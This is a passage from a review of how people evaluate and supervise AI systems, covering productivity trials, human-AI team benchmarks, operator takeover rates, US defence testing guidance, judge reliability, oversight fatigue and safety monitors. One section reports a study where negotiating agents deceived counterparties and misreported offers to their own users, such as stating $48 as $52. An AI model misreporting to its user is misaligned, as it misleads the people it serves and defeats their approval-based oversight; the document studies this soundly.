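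*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of trials like this one, compares the result with the developers' predictions. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

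The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated a speed-up but considered the estimates unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some kept tasks out of the trial because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated the speed-up. Such trials get harder to run as a tool becomes more useful, because they need people willing to work without it.

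People can also underestimate the benefit. In an earlier trial that Lobentanzer reviews, developers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork wrote the same small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Lobentanzer attributes the contrast with METR's result to task difficulty, since a short, self-contained program requires none of the background knowledge that a large project does. That is plausible, but the developers and tools also differed, so the two trials do not establish the cause.

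Physicians' expectations of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, have a similar history. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per consultation for its scribe, DAX. A randomised trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared DAX and a competitor, Nabla, with ordinary note-taking. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

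This is partly because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and about 15% of those who had one never used it. If Nabla's entire 9.5% saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, the saving in those visits would be roughly 30%. The 9.5% figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe for everyone, and the 30% figure is relevant to a physician deciding whether to turn it on, provided her visits resemble those in which it was used.

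The advertised and measured savings also refer to different things. Time spent on notes is only part of the paperwork around a consultation, and it can shift elsewhere instead of disappearing. In another study of DAX, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but physicians spent more time on records after hours. Hospitals also can't rely on physicians' own estimates. In a further study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved time by objective measures.

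Lobentanzer also attributes disappointing results to the time people spend checking the system's output. The developers in METR's study spent more time reviewing, debugging and integrating AI-written code than they saved by not writing it. The pharmacist has a similar problem. The more places an error could be, the more of the output a careful person has to inspect, and a benchmark run that ends when the agent submits its work does not include the inspection time.

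The review's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that expectations *systematically* exceed results. The Copilot developers' results exceeded their expectations, and some of the review's cases do not concern teamwork. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which hospital patients have sepsis. Its maker reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63, and at one alert setting the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The outside researchers did not need to observe physicians at work to establish that the program did worse in a new place.

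There is better evidence that the gains depend on the person. Among 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers got most of the gain, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes did worse work. The average would therefore overstate the gain for a company staffed by veterans, so testers should also report results by experience.

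### Scoring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose that AI research routinely measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI than without it. Benchmarks usually compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, and the field treats a problem as solved once the AI does better. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this steers developers towards replacing people.

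Evaluating a person and an AI working together takes at least three measurements: the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In the pharmacy, the old program alone gets 90 of 100 prescriptions right, and the pharmacist alone gets all 100 right. The two together can't be more accurate than she is, so a test that recorded only accuracy would show no benefit from the program. But she would need five hours without it and needs 45 minutes with it, so it saves her four and a quarter hours a day.

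Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the person and the cooperation as well as the quality and speed of the work. Measures of the person cover what she learns, how much effort she spends, whether she relies on the AI to the right degree, and whether she still feels in control. Measures of the cooperation include how much communication it takes and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings.

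How people and AI divide the work can matter as much as the choice of model. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) on creative writing. When a language model commented on people's drafts, non-experts' writing came closer in quality to that of experts. When the model wrote the text and people edited it, the experts did worse because they stayed too close to its version. Testing the model alone would not have shown this difference.

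*CentaurEval* (2025) makes the three-way comparison for programming problems. Of its 15 best participants, 12 reported relying on the AI for strategy and, according to their logs, worked out better approaches with it. Using the AI this way may not have caused their good results, since strong programmers may be better at discussing a problem with an AI.

Kulveit and colleagues take most seriously the objection that recruiting people, getting ethical approval and running sessions takes far longer than running a fixed set of questions. In response, they propose three tiers of testing: the AI alone for quick screening, simulated partners while developers are still adjusting the design, and real participants for systems close to release. They want to keep tests of the AI alone, and point out that self-driving cars plainly need them.

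### Is the person worth her cost?

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to decide whether adding a person is worthwhile. The researchers used 322 completed jobs from Upwork, mostly simple ones such as data entry, editing and small engineering tasks. Expert freelancers divided each job into 5 to 20 criteria and judged the agents' work. If an agent failed, it could try again with the expert's comments.

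| Agent | Jobs passed alone | Jobs passed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

GPT-5 ranked below Gemini when the agents worked alone and above it after they received human feedback. This illustrates how rankings could change when a person is involved, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the first gap was one job and the second was four. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt. Letting the agents retry without feedback would measure how much.

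Let V be the value of a finished job, s the chance of success and c the cost. Each way of working has an expected net value of sV − c. Feedback pays off when V is greater than

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L),

where H stands for the agent with feedback and L for the agent alone. If a round of comments costs 10 dollars and raises Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, V* is about 87 dollars. For GPT-5, with a gain of 14 points, it is about 71. An expert's time is therefore wasted on a 30-dollar job and well spent on a 200-dollar one.

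The formula assumes a failed job has zero value. If a failure does damage, as a wrong dose would, V must also include the damage avoided, which makes feedback worthwhile much sooner. The success rates come from 2025 models, so the thresholds need recalculating for current ones, but the method still applies.

### An agent that behaves differently with its user present

A person can change the result by correcting or ignoring the system, and her presence may also change what the system does. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents that negotiate for their users, for example over the price of a bicycle.

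In one condition, an agent received its user's preferences in writing and then bargained alone. In the other, the user answered the agent's questions in a private channel and had to approve the final deal. The other side's agent always worked alone. The study included 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models.

Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale, but there was no significant gain in two games where the players had to find trades that suited both sides. To see what the user contributed, Pan and colleagues also tested a user who answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and the gain disappeared. When the user took part only in the opening conversation, the gain was 7.0%, so roughly half of the benefit came from that conversation.

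The figure covers only the side that had a user. In a sale, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so they cannot both expect to gain if each supervises an agent.

The researchers then had a language model check the conversations for misconduct. Agents with a user present misled or pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without one, for instance by threatening to go to other buyers who didn't exist. In 14.3% of games, they also misbehaved towards their own user. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52. Misconduct was unrelated to earnings, so a tester who looked only at the deals could not have detected it. It also persisted when the user sent only neutral messages.

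An agent can lie to a user only when there is one, so the 14.3% measures a harm that tests without users miss. It is not evidence that the agents' character changed. The doubling of misconduct towards the other side is a real difference between the conditions, but the user's presence was not the only thing that varied. Agents with a user also had to ask for preferences that the others received in writing. In addition, a language model played the users, and real people might ask harder questions or lose patience.

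The result also shows a weakness in asking a person to approve what an agent has done. These users never saw the conversation between the two agents and approved deals based on their own agent's report. A user who believes that the offer is 52 dollars will approve a deal she might otherwise have refused.

### What testers measure in an operator

People who supervise drones, delivery robots or self-driving cars usually have displays and a way to take control, as well as an agent's report. A tester wants to know whether they could use the displays and controls in time, but can't learn this from measures of team performance if nothing went wrong during the test.

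| Measure | What it covers | How testers collect it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much effort supervision takes | Questionnaires, a second task, heart rate or pupil size | A dull shift feels easy even if the operator misses faults |
| Situation awareness | Whether she knows what is happening and what comes next | Questions during a pause in a simulation | The pause interrupts the work and may prompt her to look more closely afterwards |
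| Reliance | Whether she follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong | Logs of her decisions, compared with the correct ones | Someone has to establish the correct decision in every case |
| Takeovers | How often, how quickly and how well she takes control | Control logs and video | The count leaves out the takeovers she should have made |

The most common questionnaire for measuring workload is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Testers can also give the operator a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If she reacts more slowly when the robot enters a crowded corridor, operating the robot there is taking more of her attention.

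Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. To measure it in an operator of hospital robots, a tester might stop the simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask where robot 3 is, why it has stopped and what it will do when the lift arrives. The last question is a prediction test like those in the previous section, except that the operator has to answer it in the middle of her work. An operator can answer the first question correctly and the others incorrectly, for example if she knows where the robot has stopped but wrongly believes that it is charging.

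Testers report separately how often an operator follows a program's good advice and how often she follows its bad advice, because her overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether she can tell them apart. If the program is right in 90 of 100 cases and she accepts 94 of its recommendations, she may have rejected six of the ten bad ones, or she may have rejected six good ones and accepted all ten bad ones.

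### Few takeovers, for better or worse

Companies like to quote takeover rates because they are easy to count. The rate depends on the operator as well as the machine:

takeover rate = p·d + (1 − p)·u.

Here p is the share of runs in which the operator should take over, d is the share of those runs in which she does, and u is the share of the remaining runs in which she takes over unnecessarily.

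Suppose one hospital robot needs help in 2 runs out of 1,000, and its operator notices and takes over both times. A second robot needs help in 20 runs out of 1,000, but its operator is bored and notices only 2. If neither operator takes over unnecessarily, both robots have an intervention rate of 2 per 1,000, even though the second delivers medication to the wrong place or blocks a fire door in 18 runs that nobody interrupts.

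A high intervention rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a robot that often fails or from an operator who doesn't trust a good one. The driving study by Huang and colleagues did not resolve this ambiguity.

To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs to know p from a source other than the operator. She can have someone review the recordings and mark every moment that required a takeover, or she can plant faults in a simulator. If she plants 20, the attentive operator should catch nearly all of them and the bored one about two. She can estimate u by adding some runs that look alarming but don't require a takeover.

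Tests with planted faults may overestimate how many faults an operator would catch on an ordinary shift, because an operator who has met 20 faults in an afternoon probably watches more closely than one who has not seen any for a month. Longer sessions with fewer faults would be more realistic, but the tester would need many more hours to collect the same number of observations.

Accident records have the opposite problem, because a good operator can make a bad robot look safe. If an attentive operator caught all 20 of the second robot's faults, its record would be spotless. The hospital might then decide to save money by having her watch ten robots instead of one. But the record only covers a robot with a full-time supervisor, and nobody has tested the new arrangement.

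### What the US defence department asks of its testers

Armed forces have long tested equipment with its operators, but the old procedures do not suit autonomous systems well. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits in with its operators. Two US documents, which differ in authority, are meant to correct this.

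The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which determine whether a system works in realistic military use. Testers must collect data on how the system works with its users, including how well users can predict and interpret its actions, even outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers must also record how often the system performs unintended tasks. These measures correspond closely to the prediction tests and side effects discussed earlier, but the manual sets no pass mark for them, so a test team has to decide, for example, whether it is enough for users to predict 80% of the actions.

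The second document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers earlier tests, done while a system is still in development. It is described in its own text as "not a directive", so its advice on people and machines is a recommendation. It recommends measuring situation awareness, communication and clarity about who is in charge, because user questionnaires alone are not enough. It also recommends varying the operator's condition, because someone who copes well when rested may not when tired or under stress.

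The tests should depend on the person's role. The guidebook uses "human in the loop" more narrowly than usual, for systems that act only after a person approves each action.

| Role of the person | What the test should concentrate on |
|---|---|
| In the loop: approves or rejects each recommendation | Whether the interface gives her what she needs for an informed decision |
| On the loop: watches and steps in when necessary | Whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively |
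| Out of the loop: takes no part during operation | Whether the system stays reliable and within the intent of its orders |

One system can move between these roles during a single trip. The guidebook describes a driverless vehicle that finds its own way on clear roads. When it detects roadworks, it pulls over and calls a remote operator, who steers it past them. Testing the vehicle and the operator separately would leave out the handover.

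A test team following this advice might run the roadworks scene several times. In one run, the operator is free and answers at once. In another, she is helping two other vehicles, and the testers time how long she takes to work out why this one has stopped. In a third, nobody answers, because the guidebook recommends testing what a system does when it expects a person and none comes. The vehicle passes if it stays safely at the roadside. The testers would also check the return to automatic driving, because if the operator thinks the vehicle has resumed control while it is still waiting for her, nobody is driving.

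Experts can find some of these problems before any vehicle moves. The guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which experts list every command that a person or program can give. For each command, they ask what could go wrong if it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. In a 2023 case, Bowers and Thomas led such an analysis of an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network was to fly. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the pilot and the program, and a manoeuvre for returning control to the human that might itself have been unsafe. These findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The method does not estimate how likely the problems are, and its results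 depend on the experts' skill.

The Department of Defense's companion guide, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), adds calibrated trust to the things to test. Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is. The autonomy guidebook separates this trust from trustworthiness, which it treats as a property of the machine that testers can measure more objectively. An operator's trust also depends on her training, experience and personality, so one operator's trust may be calibrated when another's is not.

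The guidebook acknowledges that the defence department's models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature", and that current measures rely on one-off test cases. Validating better ones would take considerable money and specialist staff. The binding manual has a larger gap because it concentrates on systems trained on labelled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Its requirements on predictability and takeovers therefore apply to a program that labels vehicles in photographs, but not to a robot that learned its policy by trial and error or an agent built on a language model.

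## How far human judgements can be trusted

All the tests described so far use a person's answers or actions as the standard, whether she objects to a wet socket, ranks two drives or takes control of a vehicle. But people make errors. She may watch too few runs or see only part of each one. A second judge may disagree with her, and she may change her own answer a week later. Taking part in the test can also change her opinion of the system.

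### What 100 clean runs can show

Suppose an owner watches her robot clean the kitchen 100 times without any damage. If the robot causes damage with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. At 95% confidence, she can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. In general, after n clean runs she can rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

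A cleaning robot that wets the wall in 3% of runs is a nuisance, but one that started fires at the same rate and ran every day would have a 60% chance of starting one within a month. An evaluator would have to watch about 30,000 runs without a fire to show that fires happen less than once in 10,000 runs. If each run lasts an hour and the evaluator watches for eight hours a day, that takes more than ten years.

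The calculation holds only if the evaluator notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, 100 runs with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. This limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) tested a simplified emergency braking program on recordings of real traffic. The program never braked in 35,961 kilometres of motorway driving, so by the same calculation it should brake there at most about once in 12,000 kilometres. At intersections, it braked at least 169 times in 602 kilometres.

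People's time is better used judging how serious events are than watching for them. In this study, a program searched 58,564 kilometres of recordings for moments when the brake would have intervened, and three automotive engineers judged short replays of those moments. This kind of search saves people a lot of watching, but it cannot find cases where the brake should have intervened and did not.

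### What the judge doesn't see

The engineers worked mainly from replays that showed the traffic from above, without the driver's view. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which usually points to a recording error. Although the researchers had told the three engineers to flag such errors, each flagged between 50% and 97% of these events, and all three missed the same one.

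People who use software agents often see even less. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants typically looked at the final screenshot first and went through the agent's history only if the result was wrong. The most frequent error was that the agent carried out a different action from the one it listed. A user who reads only the list would miss this error, and the final screenshot may not show all the damage an agent has done.

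In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had not switched on previews of the agent's actions didn't realise that it had put four croissants in the shopping cart. But seeing more of the process takes more effort. Other participants struggled to follow the web page and the agent's messages at the same time, and several had to pause the agent to catch up.

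### Measuring agreement

If two judges give the same answer 90% of the time, they may still agree on little that matters. Suppose they each watch the same 100 runs of a cleaning robot and mark every run as acceptable or not. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge objects |
|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 85 | 5 |
| First judge objects | 5 | 5 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

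κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here p_o is 0.90. Each judge accepts 90% of the runs, so two judges who answered at random at those rates would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each judge had objected to half the runs and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8.

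Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges. Betschinske and Peters treat values above 0.80 as strong agreement and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable. When their engineers judged whether the brake had intervened correctly, all three gave the same answer for 73.0% of 204 events, and alpha was 0.70. The researchers then showed the engineers a program's verdict on each event and asked whether they agreed with it. All three answers matched for 76.0% of events, but alpha was only 0.12. Nearly all the answers were "strongly agree", so chance alone would have produced most of the matches. The low alpha means that the engineers rarely had doubts about the same events, not that the program was wrong.

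### The same judge on another day

Judges also disagree with themselves. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts mark errors twice in 90 descriptions of video clips. For the Italian descriptions, agreement between the two rounds (kappa) was 0.66 for phrasing that sounded like English, but only 0.19 for missing names. The second time, the experts marked only a third of the missing names they had marked the first time. The samples were small, but these were experts checking material they had already seen.

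Strong preferences are more stable over time than weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. Their choices were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer "slightly better" that the paper tested its models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls, where a designer may most need guidance.

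### Mistakes and real differences

When two owners disagree about a robot, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. A designer can average out mistakes, but a robot that averages two incompatible wishes may satisfy neither owner. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one forced choice per anonymous person cannot distinguish mistakes from differing wishes. For example, an even split between a quick robot and a careful one has at least three possible explanations.

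| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person contradicts herself | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't judge the clips reliably | 50% | 50% | No |
| Half always want speed, half always want care | 50% | 0% | No |
| Nobody minds, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | Yes |

A tester can tell them apart by asking some people the same question twice and offering a "no preference" option. The lasting part of the disagreement is then

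disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves.

If two people disagree 40% of the time and one person contradicts herself 15% of the time, lasting differences between the two people account for the other 25 percentage points of disagreement.

The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her memory of the first. If she remembers and repeats it, the formula overestimates the lasting part. A person who misunderstands the question the same way both times also counts as having a lasting difference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data and don't claim that every lasting difference reflects a person's values.

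When people are allowed to answer "no preference", they can disagree more about whether a difference matters than about which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement was only 0.47 (alpha). In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68.

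Judges can also review their own answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four people label the relation between pairs of sentences and explain their labels. Later they read everyone's explanations and said which ones they accepted. A label counted as an error only if the people who had given it rejected all their own explanations for it. This removes slips but keeps disagreements that remain after the review.

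Many studies discard people whose answers are unusual. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of how robots move around people, to train a program to give such ratings. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, they dropped eight for contradicting themselves and six more for departing too far from the average opinion. Dropping the eight is easy to defend, although the consistency check used only five repeated questions. The other six may have been careless, or they may have consistently disliked having a robot pass close by. If they disliked it, a robot designed to please the remaining raters would bother them.

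### How giving feedback changes a person's opinion

A person who corrects a system may come to think worse of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds. The boxes marking human faces supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, with errors in 18 photographs. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong, but one group also had to correct the boxes and believed that the system would learn from this. The system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

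In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the system's errors gave lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less, whether the system was improving or getting worse. The effects were small. Correcting accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates (η² = 0.035) and 4.9% of the variation in trust. Participants noticed real changes in accuracy, which accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much they thought the system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. The extra work may also have annoyed people.

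*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three further experiments by the same researchers, all with the system's accuracy held at 80%. One repeated the face task and separated the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system would learn from them. In the other two, a program decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the decision and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose better words.

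| Experiment | People | Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Effect of feedback on trust | Estimated accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower (η² = 0.035) | Lower (η² = 0.049) | Real accuracy varied |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Fell (η² = 0.022) |
| Textbooks, fixed order | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (η² = 0.166) |
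| Textbooks, varied order | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that feedback harms trust when people correct objective errors, such as a missed face, but not when they give an opinion, such as which words matter most. The evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. In the 2026 face experiment, the only significant effect of making corrections was that people thought the system had changed for the worse (η² = 0.037). Two of the experiment's four groups came from the 2020 study, so it is not an independent replication of that study.

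The textbook experiments do not isolate subjectivity either, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control it directly. The experiments used text instead of pictures and showed people some of the program's reasons. The topic of a passage was as objective as the location of a face, and only the choice of words left room for opinion. Experiments of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one from 2020.

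The changes over the rounds are a more general warning, because after less than half an hour people thought an unchanging system was getting worse in one task and better in the other. Yet *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers in these industries mostly measure interaction with AI through subjective ratings, such as trust. A tester who uses these ratings to compare two versions of a system should at least give the people rating each version the same role. If one group corrected errors and the other only watched, their ratings may differ for that reason alone.

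### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Long use of AI agents may also make people worse at judging them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Because nobody can test everything an agent might do before release, people have to supervise it while it works. Agents produce more steps than a person can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so users begin to approve without reading. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills needed to spot errors.

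Approvals can also create a feedback loop, because developers may treat them as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. A tired user approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training on her approvals could favour agents that are harder to supervise properly.

There is reasonable evidence that people supervise today's agents superficially. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to intervene. It reports no new experiment, but summarises a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on, and interviews in which 17 developers described checking samples of an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it. These studies are small, but they agree.

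The evidence that using agents *causes* a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Attention can fade during a task because of ordinary tiredness, and checking only a sample of an agent's work may be sensible when it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may only reflect that these people did less of the writing, and it does not measure whether they could find an agent's mistakes. The feedback loop is plausible wherever developers train on approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

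Researchers could test the argument with a long trial in which some people supervise agents for several months and others do the same work by hand. Both groups would look for planted errors at the start and the end. If only the supervisors got worse, that would be strong evidence for a loss of skill. Approval rates alone would be as hard to interpret as takeover rates.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Their remedies include having users record their own decision before they see the agent's, scheduling regular work without AI, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. Most of these would be worthwhile even if the loss of skill turned out to be small. However,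 monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, as the researchers point out, and users may dislike systems that slow them down.

### Getting better judgements

Judges should not know which system they are judging. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people comparing unlabelled texts slightly preferred those written by AI. When the researchers correctly labelled the same texts, scores for the human-written ones rose by 26% to 35%. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar bias in judgements of literary style.

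Robot researchers have adopted blind comparison too. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the robot ran every policy in random order from one starting position before moving to the next, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention therefore affected all the policies about equally. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) adds breaks between groups of trials to limit fatigue. *RoboArena* (2025) applies blind comparison across institutions and lets testers choose their own tasks and scenes. The bias from labels may be smaller for robots than for texts, but blinding takes little effort.

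Reviewers agree more when the question is concrete. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers examined 32 runs of software agents. They agreed in 96.9% of cases (κ = 0.94) on whether the agent had started editing before examining the relevant program behaviour, but in only 46.9% (κ = 0.24) on whether the run showed an implementation error or incomplete repair. A vague question may also have several reasonable readings. Betschinske and Peters found three meanings of a "required" braking intervention in the literature: one the driver would expect, one in an objectively dangerous situation, and one without which a crash would be inevitable. A tester should choose which meaning to use before asking the question. Even a precise question can be the wrong one, since two judges may agree perfectly on whether a robot touched a socket without considering what happened to the rug.

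*RobotArena ∞* (2025) found that people comparing videos of two robot policies judged more accurately when they had to explain their judgements in writing.

Showing people an agent's process helps them find errors that aren't visible in the final result, if they can follow the process. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that users missed small but important errors in an agent's ordinary record of its actions, which was long and cumbersome. With a redesigned interface, 12 participants found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster. But according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, an interface of this kind improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. A tester should therefore count how many planted errors people find, as in the tests of operators.

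Using several judges reduces random error. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. For average ratings, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. *PersonaDrive* (2026) reports that going from 13 to 21 raters of driving trajectories reduced the standard error by 21%, which matches the square-root rule. Halving the error from 13 raters would require 52.

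Pooled judgements can be very stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves. The preferences calculated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. The average is therefore reproducible, but it may still hide a minority with different preferences.

Adding more judges also does not correct an error they all share. The three engineers all missed the same overlap, and more judges watching the same overhead replays would still miss what those replays leave out.

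## Saving human time with self-monitoring, simulated users and automated judges

Careful human judgements take time, and a robot may need new ones whenever it enters a new place, takes on a new task or receives an update. In the simulated experiments on side effects, some forms of feedback worked well only after about 500 answers for one small grid. If an owner had to give that many answers for each of six rooms after each of four updates a year, they would answer 12,000 questions a year, which would take almost 17 hours at five seconds each. Adaptive querying can reduce the number of questions per room, but not the number of rooms or updates. Saisubramanian considers it impractical to relearn a model of unsafe actions from human feedback every time an agent operates in a new region.

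Programs can take over parts of human evaluation. Monitors can watch an agent while it runs, simulated users can talk to it, and language models can grade what it did. All three still depend on people, but for different things.

### Monitors that watch the running task

*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Justin Svegliato, Connor Basich, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein, describes an agent with built-in safety monitors. Metareasoning means that one part of a system reasons about how another part is working. According to the publication list of UMass Amherst's Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab, one process carries out the task while several safety processes run in parallel, each responsible for one specified hazard. Each safety process recommends a response to its hazard, and a conflict resolver decides between the recommendations. The aim is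 to keep hazards from becoming severe while interfering as little as possible with the task.

The resolver is necessary because a remedy for one hazard can make another worse. Suppose a planetary rover is heading for a crevice and there is a dust storm to its left. (The numbers are invented, and severity runs from 1 for harmless to 4 for the loss of the rover.)

| Adjustment | Severity of the crevice hazard | Severity of the dust hazard | Delay |
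|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 minutes |
| Steer left | 1 | 3 | 1 minute |
| Slow down | 2 | 1 | 3 minutes |
| Slow down and steer right | 1 | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Stop and wait | 1 | 1 | 40 minutes |

With the crevice monitor alone, the rover would steer left, which delays it by only a minute but takes it into the storm. The resolver could use a simple rule to minimise the worse of the two severities and break ties by choosing the shortest delay. Under this rule, the rover would slow down and steer right, since stopping is no safer and takes 34 minutes longer.

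Svegliato and colleagues found their system effective in simulated planetary rover exploration. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the designers of a simulation choose which hazards it contains. *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, 2023) presents the approach as a way to recover from unsafe actions in situations that the agent's model doesn't fully describe, which is a harder test than handling a simulated crevice.

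### Who decides what counts as a violation

Designers still have to specify the hazards that a system monitors. A cleaning robot that monitors only for stairs, collisions and a low battery would soak a power socket without raising an alarm. Somebody also has to decide how severe each hazard is. If the rover's operators accepted a severity of 2, slowing down would be enough and would save three minutes.

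This matters less when everyone agrees on the hazard. Some US fighter jets have a system that levels the wings and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and nobody needs to ask pilots whether a crash is a side effect to avoid. People disagree about a wet wall, which about three quarters of those in Saisubramanian's survey would tolerate.

A robot can learn to anticipate some failures without being given a list of them. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a robot learns about its own perception errors before deployment. In a new place, it uses what it learned to predict where it will fail at its task, and plans its route accordingly. The method outperformed a statistical baseline in simulation, and the researchers also validated it on a real robot. But it covers only failures the robot can detect itself, such as not reaching the kitchen,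 so it would miss a scratch that bothers the robot's owner.

Self-monitoring can also reduce how often a person has to watch a system. According to UMass Amherst's profile *Shlomo Zilberstein*, the researcher wants systems to recognise when they are struggling and seek help while staying in a "safe state". Which state is safe depends on the machine, since a car can pull over but an aeroplane cannot.

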